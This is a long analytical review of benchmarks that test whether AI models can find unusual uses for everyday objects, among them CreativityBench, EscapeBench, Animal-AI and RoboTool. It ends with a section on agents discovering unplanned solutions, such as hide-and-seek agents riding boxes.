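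Tian and colleagues gave 323 of the problems to seven models and to 252 people in the UK. A randomly chosen person's answer was correct 65.1% of the time, while most of the models scored 35–42%. GPT-4 fell short of people mainly on the unsolvable problems. When the researchers collected several answers per problem, GPT-4 was slightly better than the average person at finding a solution that worked, but it kept proposing solutions where none existed. Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 model often called solvable problems impossible. The overall score therefore mixes the ability to find uses for objects with the ability to tell when a problem has no solution.

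These models are now about three years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The marking scheme is still more useful because the judges accepted any answer that would work, but it is slow and expensive. Tian and colleagues tried standard software measures that compare an answer with reference solutions, and these barely correlated with the judges' marks (0.07 to 0.12).

Tian and colleagues designed the problems to provoke functional fixedness, but each comes in only one version, so the scores can't measure fixedness. Rolling dough with a bottle is also an old kitchen trick that very likely appeared in GPT-4's training data.

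### How CreativityBench builds a problem

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, May 2026) contains 14,280 problems set in and around the home, each with one designated answer that software can check. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 wrote a database of objects and then generated all the problems from it.

To build the database, GPT-5.2 split each object into at most eight parts. It described each part's physical attributes, such as shape, material and rigidity, and its current state, such as whether it was wet, full or within reach. It then listed six affordances for each part: its normal function and five "emergency" uses, graded from 1 for something people would rarely do to 5 for something easy and natural. Each affordance has the form $f = (a, C_u, C_e, C_r)$, where $a$ is the action, $C_u$ is any preparation the tool needs, $C_e$ is what the surroundings must provide, and $C_r$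 is what must be true of the thing acted on.

The researchers' instructions to GPT-5.2 include a pair of reading glasses as an example. The lens is rigid, fragile glass, and its normal function is to focus light. One of its emergency uses, graded 2, is to cut or pierce things. For this affordance, $C_u$ is that somebody breaks the lens first, $C_e$ is empty, and $C_r$ is that the material, such as tape, is fairly thin and no harder than glass.

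GPT-5.2 builds each problem backwards from the affordance that will be the answer. Starting from the lens of a pair of glasses, it might write about someone who needs to open a taped parcel but has no scissors. The story must not mention the glasses or hint at how they would help. GPT-5.2 then checks whether another part of the same object would work better. The lens might well fail this check, because the end of one of the glasses' arms could perhaps get through the tape without anyone breaking the glasses. GPT-5.2 would then start again with another affordance. If the lens passed, GPT-5.2 would compare it with the parts of other objects and leave out any object that offered something better, such as a door key.

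These comparisons are based on how easy each part is to reach, how safe it is, what damage it would cause, how willing people would be to use it and how common that use is. The last two are odd criteria for a creativity test, because they favour the more conventional of two solutions.

Finally, GPT-5.2 adds 3, 6, 9 or 12 distractor objects. In some problems, none of the distractors can do the job or anything similar. In others, all of them can do something similar, but GPT-5.2 rated them worse than the designated answer. The rest contain a mixture. The model under test receives the story and a full description of every object. To be correct, it must return the exact names of the designated object and part. It also has to explain how to use them.

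The benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. The database counts different versions of an object separately, such as an empty vacuum bag and a full one. Its 3,816 objects seem to be versions of far fewer originals, since the published settings start from 50 objects in each of eight areas of the home. The designated answers include both normal functions and emergency uses. If the six levels are about equally common, as Qian and colleagues intended, roughly one problem in six involves no repurposing of the part.

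### How the models scored

On average, the ten models chose the right object 51% of the time and both the right object and the right part 19% of the time. Random guessing would get the object right about 14% of the time and both right about 2% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often a model that chose the right object also chose the right part.

| | Right object | Right object and part | Right part, given the right object |
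|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 24.8% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 39% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.6% | 20.9% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 47% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% | 41% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 21% |
| People (100 problems) | 45.0% | 14.6% | 32% |

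Surprisingly, Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, beat GPT-5.2, which is generally a much stronger reasoner. Qian and colleagues conclude that discovering unusual uses is a different ability from reasoning well about them.

The paper's own marks for the models' explanations complicate this conclusion. Another model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, gave each explanation that came with a correct choice a mark from 1 to 5. For correctness, GPT-5.2's explanations averaged 3.87 and Qwen3-32B's averaged 2.65. Choosing the right object solves little if the model can't say how to use it, so suppose each correct choice earned credit in proportion to this mark, from nothing for a 1 to full credit for a 5. GPT-5.2 would then score 13% and Qwen3-32B 11%. This is a crude way to combine the two measures, but it reverses the ranking.

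Larger models did better within each family, but the gains shrank. Among the Qwen models, the score rose by six percentage points from roughly 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, but by only one from 14 billion to 32 billion. GPT-5.2 scored just over one point more than GPT-5 Mini. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that scale alone won't solve the problem. It could also mean that larger models are better at finding workable answers but not much better at finding the one GPT-5.2 had designated.

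Models did worse when the designated use was rare. Their scores were lowest for affordances that resembled only a few others in the database, and lower for emergency uses graded 1 or 2 than for those graded 3 to 5. This could happen because models partly rely on recalling uses they have read about, or because rare uses are harder to infer. The benchmark cannot separate these explanations.

Changing how the models worked generally made little difference. On a tenth of the problems, Qian and colleagues told models to reason through each object's parts, attributes and affordances before answering, and scores changed by between −1 and +4 percentage points. The exception was making word choice more random, which might have encouraged unusual ideas but mostly led the smaller models to invent objects that weren't in the room.

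The exception was an interactive version in which models had to request each object's description separately. Qwen3-32B fell from 25% to 7% and GPT-5.2 from 14% to 8%, so Qwen3-32B no longer led. Most models requested only a few descriptions before answering. In the cases where GPT-5.2 named the right object and part, it had requested that object's description only 30% of the time. In the other 70%, it must have relied on what it already knew about objects of that name.

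### When a workable answer counts as wrong

Having a single designated answer is a risk in a creativity test because a creative solver may find a solution the designer didn't think of. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that real problems have many solutions, but defend the design as a way to compare models consistently. They also point out that GPT-5.2 removed any object it judged better than the designated one.

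That filter removes better answers but deliberately keeps workable ones. GPT-5.2 has already classified each distractor of the similar kind as having a part that could play much the same role. A model that chooses one of these gets the same score as a model that chooses an unworkable object, such as a sponge to cut tape.

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite also rated how feasible each proposed action was, whether or not the model had chosen the correct object. GPT-5.2's answers averaged 4.39 out of 5 when it chose the correct object and 4.30 when it chose the wrong one. If these ratings are reliable, many of GPT-5.2's failures were reasonable ways to solve the problem. The same can't be said of Qwen3-4B, whose answers with the wrong object averaged 1.87.

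Qian and colleagues offer two replies in their error analysis. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite compared each wrong answer with the designated one and judged the designated one better more than 95% of the time. It also sorted the failures by cause, and the largest group was physical errors, in which the object had the wrong shape or material or lacked a feature the tested model had attributed to it.

GPT-5.2's original verdict influenced both results. Before making the comparison, the judge read GPT-5.2's reasons for preferring the designated answer. The lowest mark on the judge's scale was for predictions that were "somewhat reasonable" but clearly worse, so even a workable answer could get it. To sort the failures, the judge then read only a sentence explaining why each answer was inferior. GPT-5.2 may often have been right, but a fair check would ask people who haven't seen the designated answer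 whether each rejected idea would work.

The results for people raise the same question. Ten people with scientific or technical backgrounds tried 100 of the problems and did worse than the average model, getting the object right 45.0% of the time and both the object and the part right 14.6% of the time. Qian and colleagues blame the amount of text, which is plausible because a problem with ten objects describes about 70 parts and more than 1,000 attributes. When people saw the designated answers afterwards, they rated them 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness, which is decent but rather low if no other answer is counted as correct.

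Tian and colleagues' participants did far better on MacGyver's problems, where any workable solution counted as correct. The two sets of problems differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that a score of 19% on CreativityBench shows that models lack an ability ordinary people have.

GPT-5.2 wrote the objects, the problems and the answers, yet it failed to pick its own designated object and part 82% of the time. This may be partly because choosing among dozens of candidates is harder than comparing two. But if a problem has one clearly best solution, the model that wrote it should choose that solution more often than this.

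Human review was too limited to establish that the other objects would fail. Qian and colleagues refined the instructions by hand, then reviewed 0.1% of the output, or about 14 problems if the percentage refers to finished problems. The reviewers checked that each problem was coherent and consistent with its answer, but a problem could pass that check even if another object would also work. In MacGyver, by comparison, three people examined every problem.

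Another difficulty is that the main version of the test describes the relevant attributes, much like a puzzle that mentions a key's thin metal edge. The descriptions cover every part of every object, so they don't point directly to the answer, but they turn the task into a search through a long inventory for the best match. In Duncker's candle problem, people have to notice for themselves that a box of tacks can serve as a shelf.

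CreativityBench is therefore better suited to comparing conditions than to measuring how creative a model is. If the same model does worse when the designated use is rare, or when it has to ask for information, any flaws in the designated answers are less likely to explain the drop, because they are present in both conditions.

### Problems with pictures

A follow-up by Qian, Ha and colleagues, *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), addressed some of these weaknesses. Its benchmark, MM-CreativityBench, has 333 test problems illustrated with generated images. The model starts with the story, a picture of the scene and a list of objects. It can then inspect an object to see it in full and get the names of its parts, or inspect a part to see it close up. Short notes give attributes that a picture can't reliably show, such as material. The model can answer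 at any point.

People checked and revised every problem. They were supposed to confirm that the designated answer was the only valid one and to replace any distractor that would work equally well. This is a much stronger safeguard than CreativityBench had. The paper gives no human scores on these problems, so the models' performance can't be compared with people's.

In one benchmark item, a metal hand-towel hook in a bathroom keeps pressing into the painted wall, and the user wants something to stop it from leaving a mark. The designated answer is the rubber pads on the ends of a shower curtain rod. After inspecting the microfibre towel, an untrained version of the model Qwen3-VL-8B suggested putting some of it between the hook and the wall because its soft surface would spread the pressure. The benchmark marks this as wrong. Qian and colleagues explain that a towel may bunch up, compress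 or slip, whereas a rubber pad is small and durable and stays in place.

The pad would probably protect the wall better once it was in place. But the rod needs its pads to grip the wall, and they are described as partly blocked. A trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B chose the pads but didn't explain how to remove one. Most people would fold the towel. The towel is described as slightly wet, which is a reason not to leave it on paint, though neither the model's answer nor the researchers' explanation mentions this.

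The other two items that the researchers discuss in detail are more convincing, because the alternatives to the designated answer really are bad. The stiff lid of a storage bin is plainly better for trimming wrapping paper without a ruler than the rubber grip of a pen, which has no long straight edge. The plastic comb of a beard trimmer is safer than a razor blade for loosening hair and soap from a sink's overflow slot.

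The best untrained model, Qwen3-VL-32B, identified both the right object and the right part in 24.0% of problems, compared with 19.2% for GPT-5.4. The difference is 16 problems out of 333, which could easily be due to chance. Both models found the right object about 44% of the time. These scores are from the first half of 2026 and may be a poor guide to newer models, because scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive games, rose quickly that year.

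Finding the relevant object or part often did not lead to a correct answer. In 75% of the cases where Qwen3-VL-32B chose the wrong object, it had already inspected the right one. GPT-5.4 inspected far less. It had looked closely at the right part before only 42% of its correct answers, so it must have relied partly on its knowledge of what such parts are usually like.

### What training taught a small model

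Qian and colleagues then trained two small models in two stages on 868 other problems from the same database. In the first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, the models learned to imitate worked examples of inspecting objects systematically and reaching the designated answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning in these examples with access to the answer. The second stage, *direct preference optimization*, trained the models to favour one of two responses to the same situation. In the most effective version of this stage, GPT-5.4 wrote the rejected responses under instructions to sound fluent while making unsupported claims and avoiding the right conclusion.

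The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, improved most when it had both stages.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Right object | Right object and part | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 15.6% | 18.9 |
| Imitation only | 36.9% | 20.4% | 17.9 |
| Preferences only | 54.7% | 24.0% | 12.8 |
| Both | 58.3% | 41.7% | 6.2 |

The rise from 16% to 42% is much too large to be due to chance. Part of it reflects better searching. The model returned to a part it had already inspected in 47% of problems before training and 9% afterwards. Its choice of part improved even more than its choice of object. When it had the right object, it chose the right part 40% of the time before training and 72% afterwards.

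It is less clear whether the model became better at repurposing objects in general. According to the paper, the training and test problems share no scenes, objects or parts. If so, the model must have learned something that carries over to other objects, rather than just memorising that a trimmer's comb cleans an overflow slot.

The "other objects" may include different versions of the same objects. The two sets together contain 2,472 objects, but the settings of the CreativityBench database imply only about 400 originals. If the researchers counted different versions as different objects here too, the model may have trained on an empty storage bin and been tested on a full one. In the paper's appendix, they claim only that the two sets have separate problems and images.

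Even with completely new objects, the model could have improved by learning associations, such as that rubber pads cushion things and stiff panels provide straight edges, whatever object they belong to. Qian and colleagues wanted to teach these associations, and a person who knows many of them is better at improvising. But a model that applies them after 868 practice problems of the same kind is showing transfer, and its score is weak evidence of what it could work out without the practice.

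The model may also have learned which kinds of answers the benchmark's designers prefer. The worked examples all end with the designated answer and explain why it is better than the alternatives, on grounds such as safety and how common the use is. A model that learned these preferences would score higher without understanding objects any better. In the bathroom problem, both answers would have protected the wall, and the trained model scored higher because it chose the one the designers preferred.

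The reported gains are all on MM-CreativityBench. The trained model still reached 38% when the researchers changed the required reply format, so it hadn't just learned a format. A harder test would use problems from another source, such as MacGyver, with people marking the answers. Practice may transfer less than one would expect, as it did for the children who learned to make a pipe-cleaner hook but got no benefit from it with wooden rods.

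### Where the two benchmarks disagree

The two benchmarks share a database and most of their designers, but their results differ in two ways. When the distractors had affordances similar to the designated one, models did better in CreativityBench but worse in MM-CreativityBench. The more natural uses, graded 3 to 5, were easier than the others in CreativityBench but not in MM-CreativityBench.

Qian and colleagues have a plausible explanation for each result. In the written test, having several sharp objects in one room may make it easier to notice that sharpness matters. In the illustrated test, similar objects are harder to tell apart, and several objects are likely to share a natural use. These explanations are compatible, because a model that reads every description at once can easily notice what the objects have in common, while one that inspects them separately may not. But the researchers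 proposed them after seeing the results, and either could have explained the opposite finding.

The way CreativityBench selects its problems may also contribute to this result. A problem can have twelve similar distractors only if many objects can do roughly the same job, so these problems probably involve more familiar uses, which models found easier anyway. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare similar and dissimilar distractors for the same designated answer.

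The illustrated results could also be noise. If the 333 problems divide evenly among the three kinds of distractor set, each kind has 111, and a score of 20% on 111 problems has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Several models showed the same pattern, but they were all tested on the same problems, so a few unusually hard ones could have lowered all their scores. CreativityBench's results are more precise because it has far more problems, but the larger number doesn't make the designated answers more trustworthy.

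### Ordinary tool knowledge

A model can also fail a repurposing problem because it doesn't understand tools well. *PhysToolBench* (2025) tests this understanding at three levels. At the first, a model has to recognise what a tool is mainly for. At the second, it has to grasp the principles by which the tool works. At the third, it has to make a tool from the objects around it because no conventional one is available. The 32 models tested, which process images as well as text, showed a significant deficiency in understanding tools.

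*Beyond APIs* (2026) introduces a separate benchmark with nearly the same name, PhysTool-Bench. Thirteen models had to list every tool visible in a scene, then choose the tools needed for an instruction and put them in order. Models often recognized what was in the scene but failed to match the tools to the job. In MM-CreativityBench, models similarly inspected the right object and then chose another, but the PhysTool-Bench task didn't call for unusual uses.

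Some failures on repurposing tests may therefore reflect a weak grasp of ordinary tools rather than a lack of creativity. Beck and colleagues addressed a similar question in the hook task by first checking that children could pick out a ready-made hook. CreativityBench may already contain the data for such a check, because some of its designated answers are normal functions, but Qian and colleagues' discussion compares only the grades of emergency use with one another. If models also miss the designated part when the problem calls for its normal function, their low scores on the emergency uses can't be attributed to a failure of creativity. Either the models misjudge ordinary tools too, or the problems have too many good answers.

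## Agents that must find tool uses by acting in an environment

A model that suggests tucking a damp towel between a hook and a wall never finds out whether the towel slips. An agent in an interactive environment does. It has to notice the object, try it, read the result and, if the attempt failed, think of something else. (MM-CreativityBench let models inspect objects before answering, but not try them out.)

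An agent can fail at any of these steps, and a log of its actions helps show where. If it never picks up the right object, it may not have noticed the object or thought of a use for it. If it repeats the same failed action twenty times, it isn't learning from the result. The log also helps show how an agent found a solution, since trial and error leaves a record of failed attempts.

One recorded success rarely shows whether an agent understood what it did. In a blog post about testing AI, Voudouris retells George Romanes's account of a cat that opened a latched door by hanging from the handle with one paw, pressing the latch with the other and pushing against the doorpost with her hind legs. If the cat understood the latch, she could probably open a slightly different door. If she had learned by trial and error, she would probably fail with a new design, and if she had linked the trick to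 the door's colour, she might fail once the door was repainted.

### EscapeBench

*EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) turns online room-escape games into text. It has 36 games, with three versions of each of 12 scenarios. The player has to escape from a place such as a locked van and isn't told what this will involve. Even a player who knew the whole solution would need about 108 actions on average.

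The player can act in five ways: move to a neighbouring scene, click an item, apply a tool from the bag to an item, type something in (such as the code for a lock), or craft a new tool from two others.

In one puzzle, the player must use a pestle, chalk, tape and a dirty mirror to get a fingerprint that opens a safe. The solution is to grind the chalk with the pestle, put the powder on the mirror and blow away the excess, which reveals a fingerprint. The player then lifts the print with the tape and uses it on the safe. When Qian and colleagues gave these objects to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it suggested drawing on the mirror with the chalk, cleaning the mirror with the pestle and using the tape to hold loose pieces in place. In a real room, the cleaning would have destroyed the print.

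Dusting for fingerprints is common in detective fiction, so a player who thinks of it may be remembering rather than inventing. The eight people who converted the games also worked from the official guides, so if those guides are online, a model may have read the solutions. The models of 2024 did badly, so any such exposure evidently didn't help them much, but the possibility of exposure would be a serious concern if a newer model did well.

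EscapeBench accepts only the combinations that its designers wrote into it, so it can test only for unusual uses that they planned. For example, a player who tried to turn the four screws on the van's licence plate with the edge of a coin would fail unless the designers had thought of coins, and the log would record a sensible idea as a mistake.

The three versions of a scenario have the same solution but give different amounts of help. In one scenario, the player must connect a set of gears with a leather belt. The descriptions in the easy version point out that the belt would make a good transmission and that something is missing from the gears. The normal version describes the belt only as black, strong and about a metre long. The difficult version also removes the comments that players get after a wrong move. Agents generally needed more hints and actions in the harder versions.

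### Counting hints and actions

A player makes progress by collecting a new tool or completing one of the game's key steps. After 50 actions in a row without progress, the player gets a hint that gives the place to go and the exact action to take there. Every player therefore finishes the game. The number of hints roughly equals the number of steps the player couldn't work out in time.

The ordinary agent in these tests reasons in writing before each action and remembers its last ten actions. The table also includes EscapeAgent, Qian and colleagues' version with extra help.

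| Player | Hints | Actions | Progress before first hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 690 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 724 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.5 | 982 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2 | 1,950 | 7% |
| GPT-4o as EscapeAgent | 5.0 | 453 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B as EscapeAgent | 7.9 | 645 | 31% |
| People | 4.3 | 258 | 60% |

The hint and action counts are less independent than they look, because each hint accounts for at least 50 actions. For GPT-4o, hints account for at least 515 of its 724 actions.

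The figures for people don't seem to fit this rule. At 50 actions each, their hints would have taken up about 217 of their 258 actions, leaving about 41 for a game with nearly 60 tools and key steps. People probably got their hints sooner than the models did. If so, they had less time to solve each puzzle alone, so comparing hints understates their advantage and comparing actions overstates it. Nearly all of them had also played escape games before, so they knew the conventions of the genre.

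The larger models seldom needed hints to collect tools. They mostly got stuck on the key steps, and their logs show some of the reasons. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the metal card that fitted a slot in a safe, but it clicked on the safe once and moved on. GPT-4o tried a bunch of keys on the licence plate, although the description mentioned the screws. Llama 3.1 70B clicked on a magazine, was told that nothing had happened and clicked on it again. All three runs score the same on these steps, but only Gemini seems to have failed to consider a tool it had.

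### What the added method changed

EscapeAgent adds two modules to the ordinary agent. *Reflection* keeps a list of unsolved tasks and what the agent has tried on each. *Foresight* prompts the model to propose tool uses whenever the agent finds a new tool or task, and the agent then tries the proposed actions in turn.

With these modules, GPT-4o needed half as many hints and 271 fewer actions. The drop in hints accounts for nearly all of the reduction in actions, since 5.3 fewer hints at 50 actions each is about 264.

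Qian and colleagues also counted how many things an agent tried on an item before it succeeded. The ordinary agent was generally more likely to succeed on its first try, but EscapeAgent was much more likely to succeed within ten tries. For most models, then, the extra modules made the agent try more ideas but didn't improve its first one. Trying more ideas is useful in an escape room, but it is closer to trial and error than to insight.

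Better record-keeping explains some of the gain too. On the 12 games of normal difficulty, GPT-4o used 9.8 hints without either module, 6.8 with only the task list, 7.2 with only the prompts to think of uses, and 5.0 with both. An agent that remembers only ten actions will forget a locked cabinet before it finds the key, which is a memory problem, not a lack of creativity. However, the prompts to think of uses, by themselves, raised GPT-4o's progress before the first hint from 20% to 49%. They raised Llama 3.1 70B's only from 17% to 22%.

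### The Animal-AI arena

Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena in which an agent collects green and yellow balls that serve as food. Its objects obey simulated physics, so an agent can succeed in ways the designers didn't plan, as agents did in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which used a different simulator. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) describes 300 tasks for the arena, nearly all based on experiments with animals.

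The tasks fall into ten levels, and the tenth covers tool use. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two tasks from this level. In a version of the trap-tube test, pushing one block knocks the food into a deadly red zone and pushing the other doesn't. In a version of string-pulling, the food starts in the red zone, and only a U-shaped block can drag it out. Both tasks test tool use, and perhaps innovation, but not repurposing, because the blocks have no usual function to disregard.

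The tasks were first used as the secret test in a 2019 competition. Developers could train their agents with the arena and all its objects but didn't see the tasks. This is a sensible control for prior exposure, because failure couldn't be due to unfamiliar objects, or success to practice on the exact problem.

In the 2022 study, 52 children aged 6 to 10 and 30 of the competition's agents took the same 40 tasks, four from each level. The children played online at home. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well at collecting visible food and choosing between rewards. The gap was widest on the level with walls, ramps and other obstacles, where a randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child about 3% of the time, based on the published effect size. On the tool level, the agent would outscore the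 child about 25% of the time, mainly because the children did badly too.

Two of the four tool tasks were hook tasks, in which the player had to move a block to tug food out of the red zone. Most children failed them, although babies can pull in a real object with a string at about 42 weeks. Voudouris and colleagues suggest the controls caused these failures. The arena has no "pull" action, so a player must either back into the handle or turn away from the food and push. The block is also so large that the player can't see all of it at once. Children's scores were more closely linked to their experience with video games than to their age, which also suggests that the tasks partly measured skill with the controls.

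### What the agents' paths add to their scores

The arena records the agent's position and reward at every step, which helps researchers distinguish a slow, careful approach from a fast, random one when both run out of time and get the same low score.

One task put food behind a transparent barrier. The competition's two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, ran into the barrier and kept pushing towards the food. This behaviour is more informative than a low score because it suggests that they were steering towards what they could see rather than treating the barrier as an object to go around.

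Small changes to a task gave similar evidence. Trrrrr did well when the food was inside a Y-shaped fence and the agent started outside, but very poorly when the food was outside and the agent started inside. An agent with a general ability to make detours should manage both. One pair of tasks is weak evidence, but this is the same kind of test as repainting the cat's door.

Voudouris and colleagues later trained two more learning programs on the test itself, using one version of each of the 300 tasks. The better one, Dreamer-v3, would have come 25th out of 64 in the competition, well behind agents whose developers had never seen the tasks, so training on the test doesn't guarantee a good score. A simple program with hand-written rules would have come 27th. It headed for any food it detected and moved forwards to the left or right when it got stuck. An agent can therefore get a middling score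 without much understanding. The tool level remained difficult for every agent.

### Language models in the arena

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received an image of what was in front of it and replied with short scripts built from three commands, "Go", "Turn" and "Think". The models had three attempts at each task and no record of the other tasks, whereas the children could learn from one task to the next.

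The models completed some of the simplest tasks but scored close to zero on the later levels, including tool use. The children did better throughout. Adding a worked example with pictures made no clear overall difference on the first three levels.

This is weak evidence that the models couldn't see how to use a block as a tool. They had at most 30 scripts per task and saw nothing while a script was running, so a model that turned all the way around could miss food halfway through the turn. They often aimed almost correctly at the food and then went past it. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have hidden other abilities. The "Think" commands record the model's plan, so they could help distinguish a model that writes about pushing the grey block and then misses it from one that never mentions the block.

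The interface can greatly affect an agent's success rate. Bugaud (2026) tested language models on tasks based on rodent experiments and found that one model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57% depending only on how it received and sent information. In a robotics evaluation, Anthropic paused the simulator between a model's responses so that slow replies wouldn't count as failures of control. It also accounted for the presence of many classic control tasks in training data, since moving a test from paper to a simulator doesn't remove that problem.

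### RoboTool

Language models have also chosen tools for physical robots. Xu, Huang and colleagues built RoboTool, a system that turns a written description of a scene into code for a robot (*Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models*, 2023). They tested it on six tasks, grouped by the kind of tool use.

| | Four-legged robot | Robotic arm |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bridge the gap between two sofas with a surfboard | Pull in a milk carton with a hammer |
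| Sequence | Push a small box against a large one to make steps up to a sofa | Push a can onto a strip of paper with a stick, then pull the paper closer |
| Manufacture | Push away a chair that supports one end of a lever, so that the lever can lift a heavy cube | Join magnetic blocks into a stick and press a distant button with it |

The surfboard and the hammer are clear cases of repurposing. Moving the chair fits "manufacture" less well, because the robot uses an existing lever rather than making one. Xu and colleagues report that RoboTool, in simulation and on real robots, solved tasks that were impossible without tools and succeeded much more often than the simpler systems they compared it with.

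RoboTool consists of four copies of GPT-4 with different jobs. In the sofa task, the *Analyzer* calculates from the sofas' positions and sizes that the gap between them is 0.4 metres wide, which is more than the 0.1 metres the robot can cross. The *Planner* assesses how each object could be used, rejects a strip of cloth as too thin and small, and proposes the surfboard. The *Calculator* computes where the robot should push the surfboard, and the *Coder* writes the program.

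The researchers supplied much of this solution. The description listed the objects with their positions, sizes and physical properties, and gave the robot's limits. The robot already had skills such as pushing an object to a chosen position, and the *Planner* had a description of each one. GPT-4 didn't have to notice the surfboard in a cluttered room or experiment to learn that it could slide. It still had to identify the gap as the problem, which nobody had pointed out, and see that a surfboard could span it.

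The language model's training data probably helped, since laying a plank across a gap is a familiar idea. The box task is also familiar, with much the same solution as an example Xu and colleagues mention, in which Wolfgang Köhler's apes stacked crates to reach bananas. RoboTool is therefore good evidence that a language model can turn knowledge about objects into a workable plan for a robot, but weaker evidence that it can invent a new use for an object.

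It also provides little evidence about learning from failed attempts. The system writes its plan from the description before the robot carries it out, so most of the record is reasoning, whereas a cockatoo's record is mostly physical attempts to bend wire.

### More recent tests

The EscapeBench and Animal-AI results for language models come from 2024, so they may be a poor guide to newer models. In Bugaud's 2026 tests, the leading commercial models caught up with rodents, but models with freely downloadable weights remained well below them.

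ARC-AGI-3 is another interactive test, made up of unfamiliar games without instructions. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the games are meant to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1%. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on its first exposure to a game with a human baseline, so a model that finishes a level by trying everything gets little credit. For the same reason, a score under 1% doesn't mean that the models finished fewer than 1% of the levels. An earlier preview of the test ranked agents by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that an agent could take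 up to 96,000 steps in a single game, so a long search could improve its result much more than under the later scoring.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test tool repurposing, because its games are abstract and have no everyday objects whose usual functions could keep the player from seeing new uses. But some failures in EscapeBench, such as repeating a useless action or giving up after one click, are failures of exploration. A model that did well on ARC-AGI-3 would probably make fewer of these mistakes, though it might still not think of using chalk as fingerprint powder.

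Other results from 2026 don't answer this question. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) has 270 puzzles set in escape rooms, like those in EscapeBench, but its "tools" are functions that a model calls with the right values, which is the usual meaning of the word in research on software agents. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* comes closer. It reports that agents based on some of the strongest models of March 2026 struggled with the hard tasks in BuilderBench, which call for exploration and creativity, and it suggests that exploration was the main bottleneck. That fits the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 that month.

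Repeating EscapeBench with a current model would show more directly whether agents have become better at finding unusual uses. The original runs cost Qian and colleagues only $50 to $60 per commercial model. If the model needed few hints, researchers would now have to read the log more closely and check whether the model could already recite the games' official guides.

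## Evidence from AI systems that exploit unintended possibilities

The designers of games like EscapeBench plan every solution, but elsewhere AI systems have found uses that nobody planned, often surprising the people running them. Researchers mostly share these stories informally, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 of them. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from papers, blog posts and interviews. The collection mostly leaves out tests built to see whether a model would misbehave, so in nearly every case the researchers were trying to do something else.

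### Surfing on boxes

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The arena contained walls, two ramps and between three and nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that the other team couldn't move it. The hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. Neither team earned points just for touching an object. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored.

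At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to push boxes together into shelters and lock them. Some 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in. After another 10 million, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at this point, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left.

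But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box and riding the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because an agent moved by applying a force to its own body, whether or not it was on the ground. If it stood on a box and held on to it, the box moved too. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before they built a shelter.

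Riding a box is a reasonable example of tool repurposing. All the agents ran the same neural network, so the network that learned to ride boxes as a seeker had long used them as walls as a hider. Nobody knows whether this earlier use made riding harder to discover. Finding out would require comparing these agents with a group that never learned to build with boxes, much like the comparison with the chimpanzees and the hose.

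It is also unclear how much the agents understood about boxes in general. Baker and colleagues gave agents trained on hide-and-seek other tasks in the same simulated world, including navigation and construction. On some tasks, these agents learned faster or did better than agents without that training, but the differences were modest. The researchers suggest that what the agents had learned was too entangled to reuse easily.

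### A circuit that worked as a radio

The second story comes from a 2002 paper by Bird and Layzell, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Oscillators normally use a capacitor to keep time, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so the aim was to do without one. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs so far, connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. It tested every design on the real hardware instead of in a simulation.

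For frequencies above 60 Hz, each design's score was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr).$$

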